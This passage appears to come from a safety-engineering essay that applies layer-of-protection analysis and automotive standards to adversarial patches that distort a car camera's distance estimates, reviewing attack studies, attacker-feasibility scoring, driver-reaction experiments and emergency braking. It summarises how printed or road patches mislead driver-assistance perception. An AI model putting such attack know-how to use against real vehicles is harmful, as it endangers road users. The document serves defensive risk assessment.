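The analyst has to state which output is wrong, by how much, at what distance and for how long. The analyst also has to state how soon harm would follow, which other sensors measure the same thing, and whether a person would notice. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences, uses similar attributes to trace how a sensor error becomes a crash. It grades, for example, how precisely the attacker controls the error and how continuous the error is. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a medium grade for continuity. Object tracking can raise that grade to high because it carries an object over from one frame to the next, which bridges the frames in which the attack fails.

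Published results give a rough guide to the size of the error. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a paper on attacks that alter the camera's optics, reports that printed patches on a vehicle had earlier produced mean depth errors above 6 metres in real driving video, and that full textures for the vehicle's surface had produced errors beyond 10 metres. The motorway example assumes an error of 15 metres at a true gap of 30, which is severe by comparison. With an error of 6 metres, ACC would settle at 39 metres, or 1.3 seconds behind the vehicle ahead instead of 1.5. A mean error also doesn't show whether the module overstated or understated the gap, and understating it would make the car drop back.

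The TTC error also depends on whether the module multiplies the gap or adds to it. In the motorway example, the software has the correct closing speed and calculates a TTC of 3 seconds when the true figure is 2. If it derived the closing speed from successive gaps, that speed would also be 50% too high, and the TTC would be correct at 30 / 15 = 2 seconds. A constant error of 10 metres would give 3 seconds however the software obtained the closing speed, because the error cancels out when one gap is subtracted from the next. The analyst therefore has to record the closing speed as a separate output.

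While both cars drive steadily, the patch shortens the gap but causes no crash. To estimate the time to harm, suppose the vehicle ahead then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. After two seconds, the gap is down to 20 metres and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, as in the original example. If nobody reacts, the cars collide about 3.5 seconds after the braking began. A following car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared must start braking within about 2.1 seconds to avoid the collision. With the intended gap of 45 metres, it would have had about 2.6 seconds, so the patch removes half a second that the driver and AEB may need.

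For the motorway car, the completed sheet looks like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which output is wrong? | The distance to the vehicle ahead. The closing speed is correct. |
| By how much? | 50% too long: 45 m reported for 30 m, and 30 m for 20 m |
| At what distance? | At true gaps from 45 m down to 20 m |
| For how long? | In every frame while the car follows the patched vehicle |
| How fast does harm follow? | Not until the vehicle ahead brakes. At 5 m/s², contact comes after 3.5 s if nobody reacts, and hard braking must start within 2.1 s. |
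| Which other sensors see the same thing? | Radar, if the car has one, measures the true gap. Every function that uses the camera's distance gets the wrong one. |
| Would a person notice? | The patch is in plain view but need not look like an attack. The gap is one second instead of one and a half. |

These entries are assumptions until somebody tests the actual camera module. If the tests show a different error, for example one that appears only below 25 metres, the event is different and the analyst should check each credit again.

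### A road patch and the driver's reaction time

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, used a patch that looks like dirt on the road to make the lane centring of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, steer the car out of its lane within seconds. They counted an attack as a success only if this took less than 2.5 seconds, which they took as the average time a driver needs to react to a road hazard. On a motorway, leaving the lane meant moving 0.735 metres sideways.

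Across 80 scenarios built from recordings of real drives, at least 97.5% of the attacks succeeded, and the car left its lane after an average of 0.903 seconds or less. The patch had to keep working in frame after frame as the car's movement changed the camera's view, because the system limits how quickly the steering angle can change. At 72 km/h, a single misread frame could move the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres.

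The evidence from a real car is weaker than these figures suggest. A Toyota Camry driven at about 45 km/h, with its factory AEB available, hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. However, the researchers fed the error into the software at the lane detector's output instead of putting a patch on the road. They had tested a printed patch separately, at miniature scale.

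Sato and colleagues also assumed an attacker who fully knows the software and a car with a clear road ahead. An assessor can't apply the 0.9 seconds to the motorway car, where the error is in the estimated distance and the danger begins only when the vehicle ahead brakes. But the study shows why the time to harm belongs on the sheet, because a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react cannot prevent a lane departure that takes less than one second, however attentive they are.

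### When a deceived detector does not change what the car does

Many attack studies measure only how often the detector errs, which can differ greatly from how often the car misbehaves. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured both for attacks that hide stop signs. They filmed printed, altered signs from 4 to 45 metres away and recorded how often four common detectors missed them. They then removed detections at those rates in a driving simulator that included object tracking, planning and control.

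The attacks hid the sign in 5.2% to 71.2% of cases, depending on the detector. Yet the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour, in ten runs for each combination, because the tracker registered the sign before the car had to brake. At 30 miles an hour, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and one of the detectors still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames at distances between 15 and 20 metres.

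This is weak support for crediting the rest of the car as protection. When the same researchers redesigned the attack to account for the whole vehicle, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70%. The attacks that the rest of the system had stopped were not designed to get past it. The simulation also removed detections at random within each range of distances, whereas a real patch may hide the sign for many consecutive frames, a gap that a tracker cannot bridge as easily.

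The motorway event also differs from the stop sign case because the distance has to be right continuously, whereas a tracker needs only one good sighting to register a sign. The tracker's filtering removes errors that fluctuate between frames, but it does not remove a false distance that stays at 45 metres in every frame.

Both Zhang and colleagues and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) point to this difference between component and vehicle, and the latter calls for hardware tests in which the car's reactions affect what its camera records next. An assessor therefore cannot infer a vehicle's crash rate from its detector's error rate, whether that error rate is high or low.

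### Tests on commercial cars

The most informative tests on cars that people can buy concern traffic signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the cars' software and relies on patterns that work against publicly available detectors. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack three times each.

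The attack worked in only two of the 30 combinations, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and in those it worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers on these attacks had reported an average of 51.6% against detectors that the attacker had no access to.

One probable reason is that three of the four cars kept signs in memory. When the researchers showed a sign for one to three seconds and then removed it, these cars still had it in memory 60 seconds later and cleared it only when they passed the place where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once. When the researchers recalculated earlier results with this memory included, the success rates of some attacks fell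 from the published figures of about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less.

Putting 6.67% into a LOPA sheet as the chance that an attack succeeds would be a mistake, because no car in the test had that chance. Almost every combination had a success rate of zero, but two had a rate of 100%, and an attacker who has tried them out will use one of those two. The tests also took place at 5 miles an hour on a sunny rooftop car park, where the camera had far more time to see each sign than it would on a motorway. The results provide little evidence about distance estimates, because there is no reason for a car to keep an old distance value for a minute.

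Physical tests from 2026 do not fill this gap. *Beyond Crash* (2026), for example, reports physical attacks on a Donkey Car, a small hobby platform for self-driving experiments. A manufacturer that wants a figure for the event on the sheet will probably have to run the test itself, with its own camera module installed in a full vehicle.

### Why the event has no usable frequency

LOPA also needs a frequency for the event, which analysts normally estimate from field data. *Cyber LOPA* (2020), which extends the method to security failures, lists cyber attacks as initiating events alongside equipment failures and human error. But there is hardly any field data on attacks that use a patch on the back of a lorry, and better records would help only a little because the frequency depends on what attackers decide to do.

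If 500,000 cars of one model each drive 400 hours a year, and a random hardware fault occurs ten times per billion driving hours, the manufacturer should expect about two faults a year. They will occur on arbitrary roads and at arbitrary times, mostly when nobody ahead is braking hard, and one fault does not make the next more likely.

An attacker changes all of this because they can choose the place and the victim. They may even drive the patched vehicle and decide when it brakes, so the analyst can no longer treat hard braking as a coincidence. Once a patch works, the attacker can use it again the next day with almost no extra effort. If the 500,000 cars have the same software, a patch that deceives one may well deceive them all. There could be no events for years and then hundreds in a week, so an average over the whole time would not describe either period.

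Attackers, unlike worn-out chips, also adapt to the protection. If a manufacturer adds a layer that stops one kind of patch, attackers can look for another. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024) refers to the "well-known difficulties" of characterising attack likelihood and proposes reasoning about a safety margin instead, but concedes that there is still no practical measure of margin comparable to the difficulty of an attack. Marszal and McGlone (2019), in *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*, list the frequency of deliberate attack among the inherent problems of existing methods.

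*Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* (Cusimano and Gale, 2018) explains that the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems, requires a security risk assessment of those systems. *Security process hazard analysis review* (Marszal, 2016) describes a way to do this without estimating how often attacks occur. The analyst takes each accident scenario from the existing hazard analysis and asks whether an attacker who controls the plant's computers could cause it and disable every safeguard. If the attacker could not disable at least one safeguard, such as a mechanical relief valve, the scenario needs no further attention. If the attacker could disable them all, the severity of the consequences determines how strong the plant's security must be.

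In Marszal's example, a reactor overheats because an attacker closes a cooling valve. The operators depend on alarms that the attacker can silence, and the automatic shutdown runs on a programmable controller that the attacker can freeze. The team can either secure the computers or add a shutdown circuit made of simple analogue parts.

The same two questions work for the motorway car if "could the attacker disable it?" becomes "would this patch defeat it?" However, the rule for dropping a scenario is too generous here, because it suits a relief valve, which rarely fails. A driver may be unaffected by the patch and still fail to brake in time, so a layer needs more than immunity to the attack to be credited.

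### Feasibility and impact ratings

ISO/SAE 21434 replaces the frequency with a rating of how feasible an attack is. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of security research on the camera pipeline of autonomous vehicles, apply one of the standard's methods to published attacks. The method adds up points for what an attacker needs, so a high total means a difficult attack:

- **Knowledge of the system:** 0 points if the attacker needs none, 5 for partial and 11 for full knowledge.
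- **Equipment:** 0 for standard tools, 4 for specialised, 7 for custom-made and 9 for several kinds of custom-made equipment.
- **Expertise:** 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert and 8 for several experts.
- **Window of opportunity:** 0 if the attack works from up to 100 metres away, 1 for up to 10 metres, 4 for up to 1 metre, and 10 for closer contact or for attacks that need remote access.

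A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Analysts combine the feasibility rating with the impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. For a severe impact, which includes fatal injuries, the risk is 5 at high feasibility, 4 at medium, 3 at low and 1 at very low.

In their survey, Kühr and colleagues made their own choice to use distance for the window of opportunity. They also leave out elapsed time, a fifth factor in the standard, because they consider it misleading for attacks that exploit hardware. Including elapsed time could only add points, so some of their feasibility ratings may be too high.

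The survey's text counts 35 rated attack papers, but its table lists 38: 13 with low risk (scores of 1 or 2), 12 with medium (3) and 13 with high (4 or 5). Six of the attacks use printed images, stickers or objects in the scene. None of these six scores above 3, and most of them require full knowledge of the system. The five high-risk attacks on the physical scene all use light or projected images and don't require full knowledge of the system. The survey leaves out more general work on physical adversarial examples, so these scores do not represent the whole field.

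For the motorway patch, the result depends heavily on who the attacker is. The impact is severe, and the patch works from more than 10 metres away, so the window of opportunity adds no points. The other scores below are illustrative:

| Attacker | Knowledge | Equipment | Expertise | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who needs the network's full design | 11 | 4 | 6 | 21 | Low | 3 |
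| Expert who needs no inside knowledge | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | High | 5 |
| Layman with a copy of a finished patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High | 5 |

The rating thus moves from low to high, with no change to the car, if somebody finds a patch that transfers from public detectors or if a finished patch gets into circulation. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) reports the same jump for an attack on a car's internal network once the attack no longer required design data. Analysts can also rate the same fact differently. Pavlitska and colleagues gave their sticker attack a medium rating, which reflects the need to get close to the vehicle, whereas the survey's scale counts distance from the camera and would add no points for that need.

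### Whether a rating can enter a LOPA product

A feasibility rating cannot replace the frequency, because "medium" is not a number of events per year. The points behind the rating measure the attacker's effort, and the method doesn't link 14 points to any particular number of attacks. The risk values are also only a ranking, so a risk of 4 is not twice a risk of 2. An analyst could assume that "medium" means once in ten years and complete the calculation, but the result would depend on a made-up number.

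The analyst can calculate backwards from the accident target to find how often the event can be allowed to happen. Suppose the target is the 0.0001 accidents a year from the process-industry example, and AEB and the driver fail independently, each with a PFD of 0.1 against the event on the sheet. The event can then happen at most 0.01 times a year, or once a century, for each car. If the patch also defeats AEB, the limit falls to once in a thousand years. This calculation shows how much depends on each credit, and the analyst can do it without predicting what the attacker will do.

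It also shows that a target set for a single plant does not suit a fleet. Across 500,000 cars, one event per car per century means 5,000 events a year and, if both layers work as assumed, 50 crashes. A manufacturer is unlikely to accept 50 crashes a year caused by the same known patch.

The other option is to assume that the event has happened and estimate the probability of a crash. Two independent layers with a PFD of 0.1 each would give one in a hundred. The feasibility rating is not part of this calculation, but the manufacturer can use it to help decide how low the probability has to be. Each PFD then has to apply to the event as the sheet describes it. The driver's PFD is the chance of failing to brake hard within about 2.1 seconds of the vehicle ahead starting to brake, after following it at a one-second gap set by the car.

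## Whether the driver can be credited

ISO 26262 ties each controllability class to the share of people who would avoid the harm, rather than giving the driver a PFD. To credit the driver against the patch, a manufacturer has to show that enough drivers would brake hard within about 2.1 seconds, at a gap that the car has made too short.

### Controllability as a share of drivers

Annex B of Part 3 gives these shares:

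- C1: at least 99% of drivers or other people in traffic can avoid the harm.
- C2: at least 90% can.
- C3: fewer than 90% can.

The annex leaves room for judgment. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes its wording for C2, that people are "usually able to avoid harm", and warns that analysts still have to make many assumptions. For the motorway car, classes C1, C2 and C3 give ASIL B, C and D respectively, so rating the overstated gap at ASIL B means claiming that at most one driver in a hundred would crash.

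In the lane-centring study for NHTSA, analysts at the Volpe National Transportation Systems Center rated Level 2 systems twice, once for a design that keeps the driver engaged and once for one that lets the driver disengage. When the system steers too little and the car leaves its lane, they rated the hazard ASIL B with the engaged driver and ASIL D with the disengaged one. Severity and exposure on a fast divided road are S3 and E4 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from controllability, which is C1 for the engaged driver and C3 for the disengaged one. When the system steers too much, the hazard is ASIL D with either driver.

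The analysts added the disengaged driver because of reports that people misuse Level 2 systems. They cite a study in which disengaged drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning sound or vibration, and others that suggest a driver's attention takes around 10 seconds to return to the road. The 2.1 seconds on the motorway fall between these figures, so the outcome could depend on the driver's state at that moment.

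### How many test drivers a class needs

If a share *p* of all drivers can cope with an event, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drivers all cope is *p* to the power *n*. A test without failures supports a claim of *p* with 95% confidence once that chance is down to 5%. For C2, 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, so 29 drivers are enough. A plan that tolerates one failure needs more:

| Claim | Drivers needed, no failures | Drivers needed, one failure allowed |
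|---|---|---|
| C2: at least 90% cope | 29 | 46 |
| C1: at least 99% cope | 299 | 473 |

Car makers often test far fewer people. Wiggerich's *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* reports that the industry code of practice RESPONSE III accepts 20 successes out of 20 as evidence that 85% of drivers can control a situation. The formula gives 86%. Either way, a perfect result with 20 drivers does not support even C2.

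Good designs can also fail this test. If 95% of drivers could cope, all 29 in a sample would succeed only 23% of the time, so the manufacturer would usually fail to prove a class that the car qualifies for. This is a reason to plan for a larger sample, but it doesn't justify accepting a smaller one.

Only each driver's first exposure to the event should count, because later ones are less of a surprise. The drivers tested also have to resemble the people who buy the car, and the event has to be the one on the attack sheet. A test in which the system switches off with a loud chime doesn't show how drivers would respond to a system that silently follows too closely.

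### What a process plant asks of its operators

A plant operator has to meet much stricter conditions for a smaller credit. Besides the 20 minutes or so to respond, the Kenexis course, *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training*, requires an alarm ("not just an indication"), somebody always present to hear it, and procedures and training for the response. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, allow at least five minutes for the decision alone, even when the cue is unambiguous and the process is simple. They exclude the response from LOPA if the operator has to diagnose a novel fault.

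| Condition | Plant operator | Motorway driver facing the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | A dedicated alarm | Brake lights and a shrinking gap; a warning may come late if it uses the camera's distance |
| Instructions | A troubleshooting guide for that alarm | A general duty to supervise |
| Practice | Training, then about one drill a year | Ordinary braking, but no drill for this fault |
| Time | About 20 minutes | About 2.1 seconds |
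| Diagnosis | A known deviation | A fault the driver has probably never met |
| Largest credit | A PFD of 0.1, once | None if C3; a claim of 99% success if C1 |

The last row is odd because, taken at face value, C1 makes a motorist with seconds to react ten times as dependable as a trained operator with an alarm and a guide. Other rules for plants similarly limit the credit given to operators. *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009), from INERIS, a French institute for industrial risk, mentions guidance for inspectors that normally limits the responsible operator to confidence level 1. INERIS's own method permits level 2, but only with particular justification.

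Bridges and colleagues report drills at three companies in which a supervisor handed an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. In 98 drills covering 12 alarms, every operator responded correctly. Responses took 2 to 7 minutes on average, and operators had 10 to 30 minutes to respond. The analysts still used a PFD of 0.1, the lowest that LOPA allows for a person. The drills also didn't test whether operators would notice the alarm, since the card told them about it, and noticing is the step most in doubt for the driver.

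The same paper has a formula for estimating an operator's PFD, which can be applied to the driver, although it wasn't designed for cars. It starts from a lowest error rate of 0.0008 and multiplies this by a factor for practice and by others for conditions such as stress and fatigue. With one practice a year, the practice factor is about 27, which gives a PFD of 0.022. A boring task that demands full attention for more than 45 minutes multiplies this by five, to 0.11, which is just too high for any credit. Barely adequate time multiplies it by another ten, to more than 1, and if the time is inadequate, the method assumes failure.

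The method counts a response as practice only if it is to the same alarm. Everyday braking therefore doesn't count, because braking for a red light doesn't give the driver practice at noticing that adaptive cruise control (ACC) is braking too little. If everyday braking did count, the driver would have 250 practices a year, the practice factor would be about 1, and the PFD would be 0.04 even with the penalties for boredom and barely adequate time.

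### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues tested this kind of supervision on a track. In two of their three experiments, 76 people supervised a Volvo that seemed to steer and follow another car by itself, at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver simulated highly reliable automation from the back seat. After 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary dummy car or a garbage bag about three seconds away. The Volvo neither braked nor warned.

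Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the obstacle. The researchers had told every driver to supervise continuously and had given objects in the lane as an example of something the car could not handle. Reminders during the drive kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. If 90% of drivers could cope with this event, about eight of the 76 would have crashed. Chance is very unlikely to explain 21 crashes, so the event belongs in C3.

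Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the videos to find when each driver looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed generally did each of these later, and some never put their hands on the wheel. But the 30 drivers required to keep their hands on the wheel responded no earlier than the other 46.

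Trust made more of a difference. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their ratings. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, and 77% had not realised that they needed to intervene or had realised it too late.

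All of these drivers were looking at the obstacle at the end, but 70% of those who crashed had paid relatively little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Staring too fixedly at the road was also associated with crashing, and a system that only checks whether the driver's eyes point forward would not flag this.

Wiggerich ran a similar test for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, this time with a production car and a control group. Of 39 drivers who had never used such systems, 20 drove a Tesla Model 3 with its Level 2 system, Autopilot, and 19 drove the same car manually. They followed another car around a track for half an hour at up to 60 km/h. The lead car then swerved about 15 metres before a stationary target. The Tesla could warn the driver and start emergency braking but could not avoid the target without the driver's help.

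| | Autopilot | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who hit the target | 3 of 20 | 0 of 19 |
| Mean of the lowest time to collision (TTC) | 1.26 s | 3.79 s |
| Drivers whose TTC fell below 1 s | About half | None |

The difference in collisions is not statistically significant (p = 0.079), but the difference in TTC is. C1 is not credible for this event, because if 99% of drivers could cope, three or more collisions among 20 drivers would happen in only about one in a thousand such tests. C2 remains possible, because if 90% could cope, that many collisions would happen in about a third of tests. However, three collisions in 20 are also compatible with a much worse true failure rate of around a third.

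Part of the difference may be due to following distance rather than attention. Autopilot followed at its closest setting, whereas the manual drivers chose their own distance, and a longer distance gives more time to react. Autopilot's close following makes the study more relevant to the motorway car, since the patch also shortens the gap.

Neither test reproduces the event on the attack sheet. In both, drivers approached a stationary obstacle at moderate speed, whereas on the motorway the vehicle ahead is moving and shows its brake lights, which should help the driver. But the Volvo drivers had three seconds and a lane to swerve into, while the motorway driver has 2.1 seconds and possibly traffic alongside. The failure rates of 15% and 28% therefore suggest that a substantial share of drivers may fail, but the manufacturer cannot use either rate directly in its own analysis.

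### Newer experiments on silent failures

In recent simulator studies, drivers responded to hazards more slowly when supervising automation than when driving manually. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers in the hands-off condition began their first relevant manoeuvre later, and at a lower time to collision, than when driving manually. Most manual drivers acted before a hazard became urgent. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* cites evidence that drivers in hands-off Level 2 cars look less at the centre of the road and at places critical to safety.

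Drivers can prepare for failures they know about. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise situations in which the automation would predictably fail. The drivers changed where they looked as such a situation approached, and took over sooner than they did at unpredictable failures. An attack is an unpredictable failure, because the driver does not know which vehicle has a harmful patch and training could not teach them to identify it.

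Two studies from 2026 used failures that came without warning. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people overtake slower traffic in a simulator. In each of eight automated drives, the automation failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards them. The researchers had told the participants beforehand that the system might cause collisions. In one mode, the driver and the automation steered together. In the other, the automation yielded once the driver turned the wheel firmly enough. Drivers felt less in control when the wheel resisted them.

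The design has two drawbacks for assigning a controllability class. The 24 drivers experienced 192 failures, but these do not count as 192 test drivers, and the drivers cannot have been very surprised after the first few. The participants had no pedals, so the experiment cannot show how people brake. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their evaluation method, not as general findings about drivers.

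Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tried to make silent failures visible. In their simulator, 48 drivers each met six hazards that the automation missed, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Depending on the group, a display on the windscreen drew boxes around detected objects, showed the planned path, did both or did neither. A pedestrian without a box was a useful clue that the system had missed them. Showing what the system had detected improved the drivers' awareness of the situation the most, and this appeared to explain better takeovers.

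The motorway patch would give the driver no such clue, because the camera module still detects the vehicle ahead and the display would draw a normal box around it. Also showing the car's planned stopping distance could make matters worse by reassuring the driver with the same wrong gap.

### Crashes and driver monitoring

People supervising automated driving also disengage outside the laboratory, as real crashes show. Pipkorn and colleagues cite US investigations, published from 2017 to 2019, which found that drivers in crashed cars with supervised automation had kept their hands off the wheel for long periods. Wang and colleagues cite two fatal crashes in which perception failed and the person in charge was unaware of the danger: a Tesla crash in Florida in 2016 and an Uber test car's collision with a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

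Such investigations can disprove the assumption that drivers always supervise, but they cannot supply a PFD. The number of demands is unknown because nobody investigates cases where a driver braked in time. Drivers who let go of the wheel may be disengaged, but the track experiments give little reason to think that holding it would have saved them.

Driver monitoring is the usual answer to disengagement. Some cars measure torque on the steering wheel, and others track the driver's eyes with a camera. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman considers effective monitoring essential but describes how people defeat it with objects hung on the wheel or a phone held above it. Wiggerich makes the more basic objection that no monitoring system in production cars can tell whether a driver has understood the situation. For example, the Volvo drivers who were watching as they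 crashed would have passed a gaze check.

The car's response to an inattentive driver can also create a hazard. According to the lane-centring study for NHTSA, if the system switches off because the driver is not engaged, neither may be in control. A monitoring system is therefore evidence for a controllability class only if tests show that drivers who use it avoid the crash, not just that it issues reminders.

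### Controllability assumptions that automation has changed

A controllability class can be correct when analysts assign it and become wrong when the car gains a new function. Koopman, Kane and Black warn about this for fully autonomous vehicles in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019). The analyses of an ordinary car assume a competent driver who will, for example, press the brake pedal hard if the brakes lose power assistance. These assumptions have already lowered the integrity requirements of many components. A company that replaces the driver with a computer takes over all the duties the analyses assigned to the driver, and may not know what they are because another company did the analysis.

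The argument does not fully apply to a Level 2 car, because the car still has a driver. But that driver is now watching rather than working the pedals, and measurements by Wiggerich and others show that this change matters. If a supplier rated the camera module when it only supported a manually driven car, the class is based on a driver who is working the pedals, which is no longer the case once ACC and lane centring are on. An assessor should ask what the driver was doing in the scenario behind each class.

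Koopman adds that drivers supervise automation less well as it improves. A driver whose car stops at only half of all stop signs stays ready to brake, but after the car has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly anyone will be ready at the thousandth. A more reliable ACC is still an improvement against ordinary faults, because the driver has to step in less often. But an attacker does not have to wait for a rare fault, and after months of good performance the driver no longer expects one.

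Koopman also distinguishes limitations from misbehaviours. A driver can work around a limitation that is clear and easy to recognise, such as a system that never responds to traffic lights. A misbehaviour is sudden and an ordinary driver cannot correct it, so it is a design defect whatever the manual says. A manual warning about unusual markings on other vehicles would not make the patch a limitation in this sense, because it would not tell the driver what to look for.

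### The case for the driver

The case for crediting the driver is strong as far as perception goes, because no other layer in the car is so clearly separate from the camera module's error. A patch works because someone has searched for a pattern that misleads a particular kind of network, and the driver's visual system is not that kind of network. The driver can still see how close the vehicle ahead is, see its brake lights, and see it grow larger as the gap closes.

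In the experiments, 55 of 76 drivers in the Volvo and 17 of 20 using Autopilot acted in time. Every manual driver in Wiggerich's test avoided the target, so the situation was within human ability. An analysis that assumes the driver does nothing would therefore be inaccurate.

But the driver needs more than an independent view of the road. INERIS divides a human safety barrier into obtaining information, diagnosing the situation and acting. The patch interferes with the last two but not the first.

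The driver will find it hard to tell that something is wrong because the car behaves almost normally. Before anyone brakes, the only sign is that the car follows the vehicle ahead by one second instead of one and a half, which the driver may take for the normal setting. In Wiggerich's test, Autopilot followed at its shortest distance, and none of the drivers changed it, though they were free to. Once the vehicle ahead brakes, ACC may brake too, but late and too gently. The driver then has to judge whether the car is braking enough, which is harder than noticing that it is not braking at all.

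Helen Monkhouse, a safety engineer at HORIBA MIRA, explains in the University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020) that human and machine may perceive the same scene differently. The machine's behaviour may then surprise the human, which can cause a hazard. One of Monkhouse's examples is graffiti on a road sign that affects how a camera-based system manages speed. The driver is independent because they perceive the scene differently from the car, but this difference also makes the car's mistake hard for them to anticipate.

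The patch also cuts the driver's available time by half a second, to 2.1 seconds. A driver who spends one second of that waiting to see what the car will do has 1.1 seconds left to recognise the problem, move a foot to the pedal and press it hard. In LOPA terms, the initiating event has impaired the driver as a protection layer, even though it doesn't affect the driver's eyesight.

### The entry for the motorway driver

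On this evidence, an assessor should enter C3 for the event on the attack sheet and give the driver no LOPA credit, until the manufacturer has tested that event with enough people. If 28% of drivers fail, having a driver reduces the risk by a factor of 3.6, and if 15% fail, by a factor of 6.7. Either reduction is useful, but the Kenexis course requires a factor of at least ten before a safeguard counts as a layer. An analyst who enters the usual failure probability of 0.1 when the true figure is 0.28 underestimates the number of crashes by almost two thirds.

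A manufacturer that wants C2 could run the test with at least 29 drivers, each facing the event once, without warning, after a long stretch of faultless driving. The car would follow at a true gap of one second at 108 km/h, and the vehicle ahead would brake at 5 m/s². For safety, the test would have to use a simulator or a soft target, and the manufacturer would then have to argue that drivers would brake the same way on a real motorway.

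The answer could differ if the vehicle ahead brakes more gently. At 2 metres per second squared, the driver has about 4.7 seconds to start braking hard, and 90% of drivers might well manage that. Gentle braking is much more common in ordinary traffic, so it would dominate any average over all the occasions on which the gap is wrong. But an attacker who drives the patched vehicle can brake hard every time, and the credit has to hold for that case.

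## Whether automatic emergency braking can be credited

Since the driver can't be credited, AEB is the only candidate layer of protection left for the motorway car. It avoids the driver's problems of boredom and too much trust in the automation, but it needs a measurement of the distance to the vehicle ahead. In some cars that measurement comes from the same camera module that the patch attacks.

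ACC cannot prevent the crash by itself, even if it reacts perfectly. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety check in OpenPilot that limits its braking to 3.5 m/s². If the motorway car has the same limit and is 30 metres behind when the vehicle ahead brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 129 metres to stop but has only 120, even if ACC brakes at its limit from that moment. It hits the vehicle ahead at about 28 km/h. From the intended gap of 45 metres, ACC would just have stopped the car in time, but with the gap shortened by the patch, only the driver or AEB can prevent the crash.

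### How AEB decides to brake

In *Cyberattacks on Adaptive Cruise Controls and Emergency Braking Systems*, Berdich and Groza describe the usual sequence of an AEB intervention. The front camera and a long-range radar detect the obstacle, and the car warns the driver with a sound and a light. It then brakes gently, then harder, and finally with full force.

Chen and colleagues built an AEB of this kind for a driving simulator. It warns the driver when the TTC is shorter than the time needed to react and then stop. They set the reaction time at 2.5 seconds. If the driver does nothing, the AEB brakes in three stages. The TTC threshold for each stage, in seconds, is the car's own speed *v* in metres per second divided by a constant.

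Multiplying the threshold by the closing speed gives the gap at which each stage begins. The table does this for a car approaching a vehicle that is travelling at 30 mph:

| Stage | TTC threshold | Gap at 40 mph | Gap at 50 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% braking | *v* / 3.8 | 21 m (4.7 s) | 53 m (5.9 s) |
| 95% braking | *v* / 5.8 | 14 m (3.1 s) | 34 m (3.9 s) |
| Full braking | *v* / 9.8 | 8 m (1.8 s) | 20 m (2.3 s) |

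### The same AEB with a deceived distance

To imitate a patch on the vehicle ahead, Chen and colleagues added an error to the distance that OpenPilot's network reported. They took the size of the error from earlier attack research, and it grows as the car gets closer:

| True gap | Error | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m down to 25 m | 10 m | 90 m down to 35 m |
| 25 m down to 20 m | 15 m | 40 m down to 35 m |
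| Below 20 m | 38 m | 58 m down to 38 m |

The reported gap therefore never falls below 35 metres. At 40 mph, AEB starts braking at 21 metres, so if it uses the reported gap, it never brakes and the car hits the vehicle ahead. There is plenty of room to prevent this, because the car is only 10 mph faster and, braking at 8 m/s², would use little more than a metre of the gap to match the other vehicle's speed.

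At 50 mph, the same errors only delay the braking. AEB starts braking when the reported gap is 53 metres and the true gap is 43 metres. The car needs about 5 metres to match the speed of the vehicle ahead, so the delay is harmless if AEB keeps braking until the speeds are equal.

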